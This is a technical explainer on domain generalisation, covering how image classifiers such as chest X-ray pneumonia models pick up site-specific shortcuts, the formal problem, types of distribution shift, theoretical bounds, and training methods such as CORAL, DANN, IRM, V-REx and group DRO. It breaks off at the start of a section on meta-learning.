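# Domain generalisation: testing and training models for data unlike their training data

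## What domain generalisation asks of a model

Domain generalisation is the machine-learning problem of training a model on data from one or several sources so that it predicts well on data from a source it has never seen. Researchers call each source a domain, which can be a hospital, a camera, a drawing style or a country. Most machine learning relies on the assumption that data in deployment will resemble the training data, but they often differ. The usual way of testing a model does not show the resulting drop in performance.

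For example, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They trained one network on X-rays from two American institutions, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on other X-rays from those institutions, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

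The reason is that 34.2% of the X-rays from one training hospital, Mount Sinai, showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from the other, the NIH. A network could also identify the hospital from the image alone with more than 99.9% accuracy. A model can therefore score well by recognising the hospital and predicting pneumonia for X-rays from Mount Sinai. Zech and colleagues found that ranking the test X-rays only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861.

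Testing on randomly held-out data cannot reveal this shortcut. The held-out X-rays come from the same two hospitals, with the same gap in pneumonia rates, so the shortcut helps the model in the test as it did in training. To confirm this, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. With equal rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as on held-out data. With a roughly tenfold difference in rates, its held-out score rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana.

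The network did no worse in Indiana, where it scored 0.815, than inside either hospital it had trained on. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. The 0.931 was therefore misleading, and the fall from it to 0.815 is not evidence that the model got worse in a new hospital. The Indiana figure is rough, since it rests on 39 pneumonia cases.

Other models do fail on new data, sometimes in a way that AUC doesn't show. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a network on X-rays from the NIH and tested it on X-rays from Stanford Hospital. For edema, which is excess fluid in the lungs, it still ranked patients well, with an AUC above 0.82. But a working system also needs a threshold above which it flags a case, and the threshold tuned at the NIH was wrong for Stanford. The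 share of edema cases flagged fell from 0.424 to 0.008, or one X-ray out of 121. At two hospitals in Hanoi, the network's average AUC was higher than at the NIH, probably because the Vietnamese labels were cleaner.

Models usually do worse at a new site, though not always. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six radiology models, and all of them did somewhat worse on outside data. Another review, *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, points out that mixing all sites at random into training and test sets measures how well a model interpolates across a known mixture, but someone who wants to use the model at a new centre needs to know how well it will work there.

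### The formal problem

A domain is a probability distribution P over pairs (x, y), where x is an input, such as an image, and y is its label. P describes both how likely each input is and how labels depend on inputs. Distribution shift is any difference between the distributions that the training and test data are drawn from.

A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures how wrong the model f is on one example. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model in a domain is its expected loss there:

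R(f, P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

Under the simplest loss, risk is the error rate. We cannot compute it exactly because we have only a sample of n examples from P. The standard approach, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), is to choose the model with the smallest average loss on the sample, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). When the data come from several domains, ERM pools them and ignores which domain each example came from. More elaborate methods have had trouble beating it.

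*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) states the problem of domain generalisation as follows. The learner receives labelled samples from training domains P₁, …, Pₖ and must return a model f with low risk R(f, P\*) in a test domain P\* that differs from all of them. It may not use any data from P\*, including unlabelled inputs, either to train the model or to choose settings such as the learning rate.

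That ban on test-domain data distinguishes domain generalisation from related problems. The table below follows Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in comparing settings by the data each one allows. It adds the single-source case, which *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) treats separately.

| Setting | Data available in training | Where the model must do well |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Labelled data from one domain | The same domain |
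| Multi-task learning | Labelled data from several domains | Those same domains |
| Transfer learning | Data from other domains or tasks, plus some labelled data from the target | The target |
| Domain adaptation | Labelled data from the training domains, plus (usually unlabelled) data from the target | The target |
| Domain generalisation, several sources | Labelled data from several domains | An unseen domain |
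| Domain generalisation, single source | Labelled data from one domain | An unseen domain |

Domain adaptation is the most closely related problem, and it is easier. If a hospital can provide a few thousand unlabelled X-rays before the model goes live, the developer can at least see how they differ from the training images. However, somebody has to collect data and adjust the model again for every new hospital.

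Single-source generalisation is harder in a different way, because a learner with only one training domain cannot compare domains to find which patterns hold in all of them and which hold only in some. The knowledge that separates stable patterns from accidental ones therefore has to come from outside the data.

### Average risk and worst-case risk

"Low risk in an unseen domain" is still ambiguous, because there are many unseen domains. It can mean the lowest average risk over a distribution Q of domains, such as all the hospitals that might buy the model. The goal is then to minimise the expected value of R(f, P) when P is drawn from Q. It can also mean the lowest risk in the worst of a fixed set of possible domains, in which case the goal is to minimise the maximum of R(f, P) over the set.

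Average error and worst-case error can rank two models differently. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives a toy example. Model A has an error rate of 0.3 in every domain. Model B makes no errors in half of the domains and has an error rate of 0.5 in the other half. Model B has the lower average error (0.25 against 0.3), but model A has the lower worst-case error (0.3 against 0.5). Given equal amounts of data from each domain, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) selects model B. If the domains are hospitals and the task is a yes-or-no diagnosis, model B is no more accurate than a coin toss in half of them.

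The right goal depends on who bears the consequences of errors. A company that pays for each mistake might reasonably choose model B, but a regulator probably would not. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) argue in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* that averages hide domains where a model does badly, while worst-case training produces overcautious models that guard against domains nobody will meet. They propose a middle course, which is to choose a proportion α, say 0.9, and minimise the risk level that the model stays within in that proportion of domains. Setting α to 1 gives worst-case training. In the toy example, model A wins when α is above 0.5 and model B wins otherwise.

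For the average-case goal, the scarce resource is training domains rather than examples. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) proves an upper bound on average risk in new domains, for losses between 0 and 1. The bound consists of the training error, terms for how flexible the model is, and two terms for sampling error. With n training domains and m examples in each, the sampling terms are 3√(ln(2/δ)/2mn) and 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n), where δ sets how confident the bound is. The second term does not contain m, so extra examples per domain cannot shrink it. At 90% confidence (δ = 0.05) and with five training domains, it comes to about 1.8, which makes the bound uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. Getting that term down to 0.1 would take about 1,660 domains. Bounds like this are typically very loose, and models do much better in practice. Still, it seems right that X-rays from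 a third hospital would help more than another million from Mount Sinai.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Even unlimited training domains would not be enough if the test domain could be anything. A model trained on any number of hospitals might be used in either of two new ones, which have identical X-rays but with the labels "pneumonia" and "healthy" swapped. The training data are the same in both cases, so any method returns the same model. If that model has a 20% error rate in one hospital, it has an 80% error rate in the other. The two rates always add up to 100%, so the worse of them is never below 50%.

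Nobody expects to encounter the reversed hospital, but this is an assumption about how domains differ, and it does not come from the training data.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* that allowing only a few simple candidate rules does not guarantee domain generalisation. In their setting there are infinitely many possible inputs, and the true rule answers yes or no to each. The learner sees the answers for a finite portion of the inputs and must recover the rule for all of them. With more than two candidate rules, no fixed amount of training data is enough for every way of dividing the inputs into seen and unseen.

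Three rules that each give one of two possible answers are enough to show why. At least two of them must agree on any given input, and since there are infinitely many inputs, some pair must agree on infinitely many of them. If the training set contains only those inputs, no amount of data can distinguish the two rules. Exact recovery is a stricter requirement than low risk, so the theorem does not apply directly to X-ray classifiers. But it does show that a guarantee depends on both the model class and the particular split between training and test domains.

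Restricting the domains can make generalisation possible. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) contains a negative result for unrestricted domains and a positive one for a narrow family, in which the inputs of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in every domain, with the same covariance up to a scaling factor. Linear classifiers can generalise to new domains in this family, given enough training domains. The number of training domains needed grows with the dimension of the input and with the square of the number of classes, and it quadruples when the permitted error is halved.

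A good assumption is usually hard to find because real images do not follow simple Gaussian distributions. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) describes the search as a balance, since the assumption has to be roughly true in problems people care about and also strong enough for some algorithm to exploit. For the pneumonia model, a plausible assumption is that pneumonia looks much the same in the lungs wherever the patient is, while the link between a hospital's image style and the disease does not hold elsewhere.

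### Where the formulation came from

Domain generalisation started as a problem in classifying blood cells. In *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011) wanted to automate a step in flow cytometry, a technique that measures the properties of individual cells. In this step, a specialist has to mark by hand which cells in a patient's sample are of the relevant type, such as lymphocytes, a kind of white blood cell. Samples vary between patients for biological and technical reasons, so each patient is a domain. Blanchard, Lee and Scott assumed that all patients' distributions are themselves drawn from one distribution over distributions, and the average-case goal comes from this assumption.

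Their predictor takes in both the cell to be classified and the whole unlabelled sample it belongs to, so that it can adjust to the patient. Trained on 10 people and tested on 25 others, it misclassified 2.29% of cells, slightly fewer than the 2.32% for simply pooling the data. It doesn't strictly fit the definition above, because it uses unlabelled data from the test domain, although it does so without retraining.

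Blanchard, Lee and Scott called their problem "learning marginal predictors". The name "domain generalisation" came from Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017) adopted it for the longer version of the original work, *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*. Muandet and colleagues defined a domain as a joint distribution over inputs and labels. They explicitly assumed that the probability of a label given the input, P(y|x), stays stable between domains or varies smoothly with the distribution of inputs. This is reasonable for blood samples, because a cell's chemistry determines its type in much the same way in every patient.

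The choice of method matters more when P(y|x) changes from domain to domain. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that, in this case, a model that also uses information about the domain can do strictly better than pooled ERM.

At about the same time, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros found a similar problem in computer vision. According to Zhou and colleagues, a classifier for pictures of people in their experiment had 99.6% accuracy on the image collection it was trained on and 11.8% on a different collection.

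### Pretraining, fine-tuning and zero-shot classification

Very few image models still learn only from the training domains, although the definitions so far treat models as if they did. In pretraining, developers train a network on a large general collection of data, often many millions of images. In fine-tuning, they continue training it on the smaller labelled dataset for the task. In 2018, Zech and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs.

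In zero-shot classification, a model pretrained on images and their captions classifies a new image without any labelled examples for that task. It compares the image with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a stove", and picks the closest match.

The test domain may not be truly unseen by a pretrained model, because the large pretraining collection may already contain pictures from it. Pretraining also does not reliably remove the hospital shortcut. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten publicly available networks pretrained for use on images of tissue samples. All ten strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from, and the centre was easier to predict from their internal representations than the type of cancer. When classifiers built on these networks got the cancer type wrong, it was specifically because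 images from the same centre that showed a different cancer misled them.

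## Identifying what differs between training and test data

A model can lose accuracy on new data for several reasons, and the remedies differ. If the new images show scenes that the training set lacked, a more varied training set may help. If the new labels follow a different definition, more images with the old labels will not. To separate these cases, we can write the joint distribution of inputs and labels as a product in two ways:

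P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y).

P(x) describes which images appear and how often, and P(y|x) gives the probability of each label for a given image. P(y) is how common each class is, and P(x|y) describes what the images in each class look like. The table shows how the main kinds of distribution shift would affect a model that sorts photos into cats and dogs.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
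|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Which images appear, P(x) | The label probabilities for a given image | Most training photos show animals in daylight, and most test photos show them at dusk |
| Label shift | How common each class is, P(y) | What each class looks like | Dogs make up half of the training photos but a fifth of the test photos |
| Concept shift | The label probabilities for a given image | Often P(x) | When a photo shows both animals, the training label names the one in front and the test label names the larger one |
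| Subpopulation shift | The proportions of groups within the data | What each group looks like | Most training cats are indoors and most training dogs outdoors, and the test photos reverse this |

*Mind the GAP* (2024) defines subpopulation shift in terms of groups, such as "cats indoors". Each group g has its own distribution p_g, and the test distribution is the mixture Σ β_g p_g, with weights β_g that are unknown during training. *Change is Hard* (2023) uses the term more broadly, to include the case where an attribute is absent from the training data.

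These categories overlap. Label shift, for example, usually changes P(y|x) too. Suppose half of the training photos show dogs and the other half cats, and a collar is visible on 80% of the dogs and 10% of the cats. Then 89% of the training photos with a collar show dogs. If dogs make up a fifth of the test photos and nothing else changes, 67% of the test photos with a collar show dogs.

How likely P(y|x) is to change for other reasons depends on where the labels come from. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) suggest that P(y|x) is often stable when people label what they see in an image. It is less likely to be stable when the label comes from elsewhere, such as a biopsy result paired with an X-ray. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites evidence that concept shift accounts for most of the performance loss across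 a wide range of real datasets.

### What we can and cannot learn without test labels

Unlabelled test images are enough to detect many changes in P(x). A developer can train a classifier to tell training images from test images and try it on held-out examples of both. If it does much better than chance, the two sets of images differ.

Labelled test images can be used to check the other factors. Counting the images in each class in both datasets shows whether P(y) has changed, and comparing the labels of similar images shows whether P(y|x) has. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) points out that comparing labels works only for inputs that occur in both datasets. If the training set contains no photos taken at night, it has no labels to compare with those of the night photos in the test set.

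Without test labels, we cannot in general tell which shift has happened or how accurate the model now is. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that accuracy in the test domain is identifiable only if the training distribution, the unlabelled test inputs and our assumptions together determine a unique P(y|x) in that domain.

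The collars show why. Take a simple model that answers "dog" when it detects a collar and "cat" otherwise. Its error rate on the training data is 15%. In a new batch of unlabelled photos, the share with a collar has fallen from 45% to 24%. There are at least two explanations:

- **Label shift:** dogs now make up 20% of the photos, and they wear collars as often as before. The model's error rate has fallen to 12%.
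- **Covariate shift:** photos with collars are rarer, but 89% of them still show dogs, as do 18% of the photos without collars. The error rate has risen to 16.5%.

Both explanations fit the unlabelled data perfectly, so no analysis of those data can decide between them.

Estimates of accuracy from unlabelled data can still be useful. Garg and colleagues' method uses held-out training-domain examples to choose a confidence threshold, so that the share of examples above it equals the model's accuracy on them. The share of test images above the same threshold is the estimated test accuracy. These estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but the researchers also proved that the method must fail for some shifts. Labelling some test images is safer. A random sample of 400 gives the accuracy to within about five percentage points at 95% confidence, whatever the shift.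 The rules of domain generalisation allow these labels to be used for evaluating the finished model, though not for building it.

### Spurious correlations and Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate spurious correlations with a thought experiment about cows and camels. In most of the training photos, cows are in green pastures and camels are in deserts. A network can then do well by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it will fail on a cow on a beach. The link between one feature, the background, and the label has changed, while P(y|x) has not, because a cow on a beach is still a cow.

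To study the problem under controlled conditions, they built a dataset called Colored MNIST. It starts from MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and the construction has three steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, which is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 25% to get the final label.
3. Colour the digit red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but swap the colour with some probability. This probability is 20% in one training domain, 10% in the other and 90% in the test domain.

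A model that uses only the digit's shape can reach at most 75% accuracy in every domain, because the preliminary label it recovers matches the final label 75% of the time. A model that uses only colour gets 80% in one training domain and 90% in the other, or 85% on average, but only 10% in the test domain. Combining the two features does not improve training accuracy, because colour is right more often than shape when they disagree. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) therefore favours colour.

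In Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment, a network trained with ERM had 87.4% accuracy on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain. Both figures are a little above what colour alone would give, probably because the network memorised some training labels and partly used shape. The same kind of network trained on greyscale versions of the images had 73.0% accuracy on the test domain.

In Colored MNIST, unlike the example of the cow on the beach, P(y|x) changes between training and test. A red 7 has the label 1 about 94% of the time in training and 25% of the time in the test domain. Label noise makes this change possible because the image no longer determines the label.

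The training data do contain a clue that colour is unreliable. Its link with the label varies between the two training domains, while shape's link does not. Invariant risk minimisation, the training method the dataset was meant to test, relies on this difference. If colour had matched the label 85% of the time in both domains, the clue would be missing. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove that without such variation even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the stable features. A few varied domains can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

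A stable feature does not have to be a cause of the label. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example with two training domains and a test domain. A classifier that uses an unstable feature has error rates of 1% and 4% in the training domains and 49% in the test domain. One that uses only the causes of the label has an error rate of 20% in all three domains. A classifier that uses a consequence of the label has low and similar error rates of 3%, 5% and 4%, because that consequence arises in the same way in every domain.

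### A bound on error in the test domain

The best-known theoretical result about error under distribution shift comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns a yes-or-no classifier h, chosen from a set H of possible classifiers, with a training domain S and a test domain T:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

With finite samples there is an additional term, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows. The other terms are:

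- **ε_T(h) and ε_S(h)** are the classifier's error rates in the test and training domains.
- **d(S, T)**, the HΔH-divergence, measures how differently the domains look to classifiers in H. Take any two of these classifiers and find how often they disagree in each domain. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs. We can estimate it without labels.
- **λ** is the lowest total error, adding both domains together, that any single classifier in H can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in H works well in both domains. Calculating it requires test labels.

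The proof compares h with h\*, the classifier that achieves this lowest total. In the test domain, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½ d(S, T) higher in the test domain than in the training domain, where it is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

Colored MNIST is a hard case for the bound. Suppose the training domains are pooled and H contains only the shape rule, the colour rule, their opposites and the two constant answers. Shape and colour disagree on 32.5% of the training images and 70% of the test images, so the divergence term is 0.375. The shape rule has the lowest total error, so λ is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. For the colour rule, the bound is 0.15 + 0.375 + 0.5 = 1.025. The true error rate is 0.9, so the bound is correct, but it's useless because no error rate can exceed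 1. For the shape rule, the bound is even higher, at 1.125, although the true error rate is only 0.25. For a fixed H, the last two terms are the same for every classifier, so the bound can only rank classifiers by their training-domain error.

Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, tested how well the theory explains real results. They trained about 12,000 networks with ERM on three image datasets: RotatedMNIST, whose domains are rotation angles; VLCS, which combines four photo collections; and PACS, which contains photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They calculated the terms from each network's own internal features, so the divergence and λ could differ between networks.

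The bounds were loose because of the divergence term. λ was usually small, so a single classifier could have handled both domains, but the domains remained easy to tell apart, even in networks that generalised well. A network can represent sketches and photos very differently and still put the dogs from both on the same side of its decision boundary.

The bound was also poor at predicting which networks would do best. Vedantam and colleagues measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Without λ, which is unknown in practice, three versions of the bound had rank correlations with test-domain error of only 0.03 to 0.15. Training-domain validation error alone had a correlation of 0.712, so adding the divergence made the prediction much worse. This makes the bound a bad way to choose a model, though the theory explains well what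 could go wrong. The best single measure was the average uncertainty of the network's predictions on unlabelled test images, at 0.734, but it beat validation error only on RotatedMNIST.

### Failure to extrapolate and dependence on a biased feature

A model can fail because the test domain contains something new, or because it relies on a familiar feature whose link with the label has changed. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, call these situations diversity shift and correlation shift, and measure both. Let z be a feature that does not determine the label, with density p in training and q in testing:

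D_div = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over values of z found in only one domain.

D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over values found in both.

Each measure runs from 0 to 1. If z is the colour in Colored MNIST, diversity shift is 0 and correlation shift is 0.75. For real images, Ye and colleagues trained a network to distinguish the domains and applied the formulas to the features it learned, which requires labels from both domains. They found that diversity shift dominates in PACS. Most of the training methods they tested beat ERM on at most one of the two kinds of dataset.

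The distinction also helps to predict when pretraining will work. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) found in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* that pretraining helps models extrapolate but does not correct biases in the fine-tuning data. They first proved a version of this for logistic regression, a simple model that gives each feature a weight. If a feature is always zero in the training data, training never changes its weight, so the starting value, which pretraining can improve, still matters when the feature appears in the test data. But the training data alone determine how the model treats inputs like those it was trained on.

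They then tested the idea on altered versions of ImageNet. They measured effective robustness, which here means how far a model's accuracy on the shifted data exceeds that expected of a model trained from scratch with the same accuracy on the original distribution. In two of the tests, nothing in the test images was new. One added a colour tint that matched the class in training but not in testing, and the other changed the class frequencies. Pretrained models had almost no effective robustness in these two tests, but a substantial amount when the test images had tints absent from training or were upside down.

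Natural shifts gave a similar but less clear result. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 55 pretrained models with 78 trained from scratch. On ImageNet Sketch, a set of drawings, some pretrained models had substantial effective robustness, and the benefit was larger for drawings that looked unlike ImageNet photos. On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set that closely resembles ImageNet, no model gained more than 1.80 percentage points overall, and the average gain was very small even on images that looked unlike ImageNet photos. The researchers suggest that ImageNet-V2 may contain more difficult images, which is a different kind of shift from new or biased features.

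If pretraining enables a model to extrapolate, a small dataset without the bias may be enough for fine-tuning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this by training models to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos in which 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. When they fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, on the whole collection, it was hardly more robust than models trained from scratch. They then fine-tuned it on just 64 images, pairing photos of women with copies edited to change only the hair colour. This model had high overall accuracy and was much more robust, although its fine-tuning data contained no men. Models trained from scratch needed many more of these paired images to reach a comparable accuracy.

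## Training methods that use several domains

ERM ignores which domain each example came from, so it cannot take advantage of differences between the training domains, such as the varying link between colour and label in Colored MNIST. Many methods designed for domain generalisation try to use those differences by adding a penalty to the training loss. They minimise

Σ R_e(f) + λ · penalty(f),

where R_e(f) is the average loss of model f on training domain e, and λ controls the strength of the penalty. Setting λ to 0 gives ERM with equal weight for each domain. The penalty is small when some quantity is the same in all the training domains, and the methods differ in which quantity that is. "Features" in the table are the numbers that a network computes from an image and passes to its final classification layer.

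| Method | What should be equal across domains | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL (correlation alignment) | The mean and covariance of the features | Squared differences between them |
| MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) | The whole distribution of the features | A distance between distributions |
| DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) | The whole distribution of the features | How well a second classifier can guess the domain |
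| IRM (invariant risk minimisation) | The best classifier for the features | How far the shared classifier is from the best one in each domain |
| V-REx (variance risk extrapolation) | The risk | The variance of R_e |

### Feature alignment

CORAL, MMD and DANN assume that useful features have the same distribution everywhere. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, developed their version for domain adaptation and matched the covariance of features between labelled training data and unlabelled test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version for domain generalisation compares every pair of training domains instead, and matches the means as well. For domains i and j, the penalty is

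‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖²/d + ‖Cᵢ − Cⱼ‖²/d²,

where μ is the mean of the d features, C is their covariance matrix and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. Each training step takes a batch of images from every domain, computes the classification loss and the penalty, and updates the whole network to reduce their weighted sum. The penalty would be useless alone, because a network can bring it to zero by giving every image the same features.

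Two distributions can share a mean and covariance and still differ, a limitation that *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges. MMD can detect such differences. It uses a kernel k, which measures the similarity of two feature vectors, and its square is

E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(w, w′)] − 2E[k(z, w)],

where z and z′ come from one domain and w and w′ from the other. With a Gaussian kernel, this is zero only if the distributions are identical.

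DANN trains a second classifier to predict the domain from the features, while the main network learns features that make this difficult. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) does both in one step with a gradient reversal layer between the features and the domain classifier. The layer passes features forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. The same update therefore improves the domain classifier and makes the features less useful to it. Training aims for a saddle point, where neither network can improve on its own objective if the other stays fixed.

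All three methods can destroy useful information when label frequencies differ between domains. In the pneumonia study, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed the disease, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. If the features are perfectly aligned, so that they have the same distribution at both hospitals, any classifier that uses them must flag the same share of X-rays at both. If it flags 10%, for example, its error rate is at least 24.2% at Mount Sinai and 8.8% at the NIH. Whatever share it flags, the two error rates add up to at least 33%. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) makes the same point about adversarial alignment in general. CORAL's constraint is weaker, but equal mean features still produce equal mean scores, because the final layer is linear.

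Aligning each class separately avoids this problem. It can still remove useful information if a class looks different across domains, for example because one hospital's pneumonia cases are more severe.

Penalties can also make a model worse at the basic task. Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, compared published results on nine problems in WILDS, a collection of real-world distribution shifts. CORAL had a smaller gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance than ERM on seven of them. But ERM had better out-of-distribution performance on seven, because CORAL lost so much in-distribution performance. They propose reducing the penalty only as far as possible without raising the training loss. They acknowledge that this does not help when a shortcut works on the training data, because giving up the shortcut always raises the training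 loss.

### Invariant risk minimisation

IRM allows the features' distribution to change, but assumes that their relationship with the label is stable. Arjovsky and colleagues look for features Φ and a classifier w that

minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ), such that w is the best possible classifier on Φ in every training domain.

In Colored MNIST, colour is more reliable in one training domain than in the other. A classifier based on colour should be more confident in that domain, so no single colour-based classifier is best in both. Shape is equally reliable in both domains, so the same shape-based classifier can be best in both, which satisfies the constraint.

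This problem is hard to solve because each constraint contains another optimisation problem. The practical version, IRMv1, minimises

Σ [R_e(f) + λ · (∂R_e(w·f)/∂w at w = 1)²].

Here w is a number that multiplies the model's scores. The derivative measures whether making all the scores slightly more or less extreme would reduce the loss in domain e. If it would, the model's confidence is wrong for that domain and the penalty is positive. For each domain, each training step computes the derivative on two batches and multiplies the two results, because squaring the noisy derivative from a single batch would overestimate the penalty on average.

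IRM reached 66.9% accuracy in the test domain of Colored MNIST, compared with 17.1% for ERM. However, IRM is not expected to outperform ERM when only P(x) changes, because every feature's relationship with the label is then stable.

### Objections to IRM, and the replies

One objection is that IRM needs too many domains. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) assumed unlimited data and analysed a model in which some features have a stable link with the label, while the link for d other features varies between domains. When the observed inputs are a linear function of these features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more than d training domains. With d or fewer, it relies on unstable features, and some predictor that uses only unstable features even has a lower training risk than the invariant one. Real images could easily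 have hundreds of unstable features, while standard datasets have three to five training domains.

The problem is worse in the non-linear case, where Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that some predictors almost perfectly satisfy the IRMv1 objective without being invariant. Such a predictor behaves like the invariant one near the training data and like ERM elsewhere. Its accuracy is close to zero in a sufficiently distant test domain where the unstable correlations are reversed. The same results apply to V-REx and similar methods.

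Kamath, Tangella and colleagues showed in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that IRMv1 can also fail to do what IRM intends. They reduced Colored MNIST to two yes-or-no inputs, "shape" and "colour". In one example, shape is wrong 10% of the time in every domain, while colour is wrong 20% and 25% of the time in training and 90% in testing. The test loss (half the squared error) is 0.18 for true IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the version of IRM that IRMv1 approximates. That version checks only whether rescaling the scores would help, and predictors that use colour can pass this check. Adding more training domains does not necessarily solve the problem. In this example, though, all three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers, so the damage is limited to the model's confidence.

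There are several replies to these objections:

- Arjovsky and colleagues had already conceded that their own theorem requires many domains. They called it pessimistic, because two domains were often enough in their experiments.
- Rosenfeld and colleagues' non-linear example depends on training domains that barely overlap, so that a network can memorise which is which. According to Kamath and colleagues, other researchers have argued that IRM can beat ERM only when the domains overlap substantially. In Colored MNIST they overlap completely.
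- The penalty may be at fault rather than the idea. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) replaces it with a requirement that the model's average output for each label be the same in every domain. On one version of Colored MNIST, this gave a test loss of 0.29, close to the ideal of 0.24, while ERM had 0.73 and the better of two ways of training IRMv1 had 0.47. The other way had 0.69, which is the loss of a model that always answers "50%".

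These replies support using IRM when there are few unstable features and the domains overlap, but they do not show that it works on photographs with three or four training domains.

### Equal risks and worst-case risk

V-REx assumes that a model with equal risk in all the training domains will keep that risk in new ones, even if the domains there differ more strongly. It minimises

Σ R_e(f) + β · Var(R₁, …, R_m).

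In Colored MNIST, a model that uses colour has error rates of 20% and 10% in the two training domains, and one that uses shape has 25% in both. If we treat these error rates as the risks, the V-REx objective is lower for the model that uses shape when β is above 80.

Each training step gives domain e a weight of 1 + 2β(R_e − R̄)/m, where R̄ is the average risk, so domains with above-average risk count for more. A domain with a very low risk can get a negative weight, and training then makes the model worse there. This is useful if the low risk comes from a shortcut, but harmful if the other domains are noisier. If 10% of one hospital's labels are wrong and another's are all correct, equalising their risks means making the model worse at the second hospital. IRM handles differences in noise better. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) point out that V-REx lacked a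 theoretical justification, and propose a slightly modified penalty that has one.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the highest risk across the training domains, max R_e(f). It keeps a weight q_e for each domain. At each step, it multiplies each q_e by exp(ηR_e), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then updates the model to reduce Σ q_e R_e. The weights gradually concentrate on the domains where the model does worst.

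Unlike V-REx, group DRO never gives a domain a negative weight, so it protects against new mixtures of the training domains but not against more extreme shifts. On Colored MNIST, it would favour a classifier that uses colour over one that uses shape, because the highest error in any training domain is 20% for colour and 25% for shape.

Group DRO is more useful when the training data contain some examples that contradict the shortcut, such as blond men in CelebA, and the developer can label them as a group. Even then, a large network can fit all the training data perfectly, so the groups have no differences in training loss for group DRO to correct. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) found that group DRO failed for this reason until they added strong regularisation or stopped training early. Accuracy in the worst group then rose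 by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

### Simulating new domains

Meta-learning for domain generalisation (MLDG), introduced in *Learning to Generalize* (2017), imitates the move to a new domain during training. Each step works as follows:

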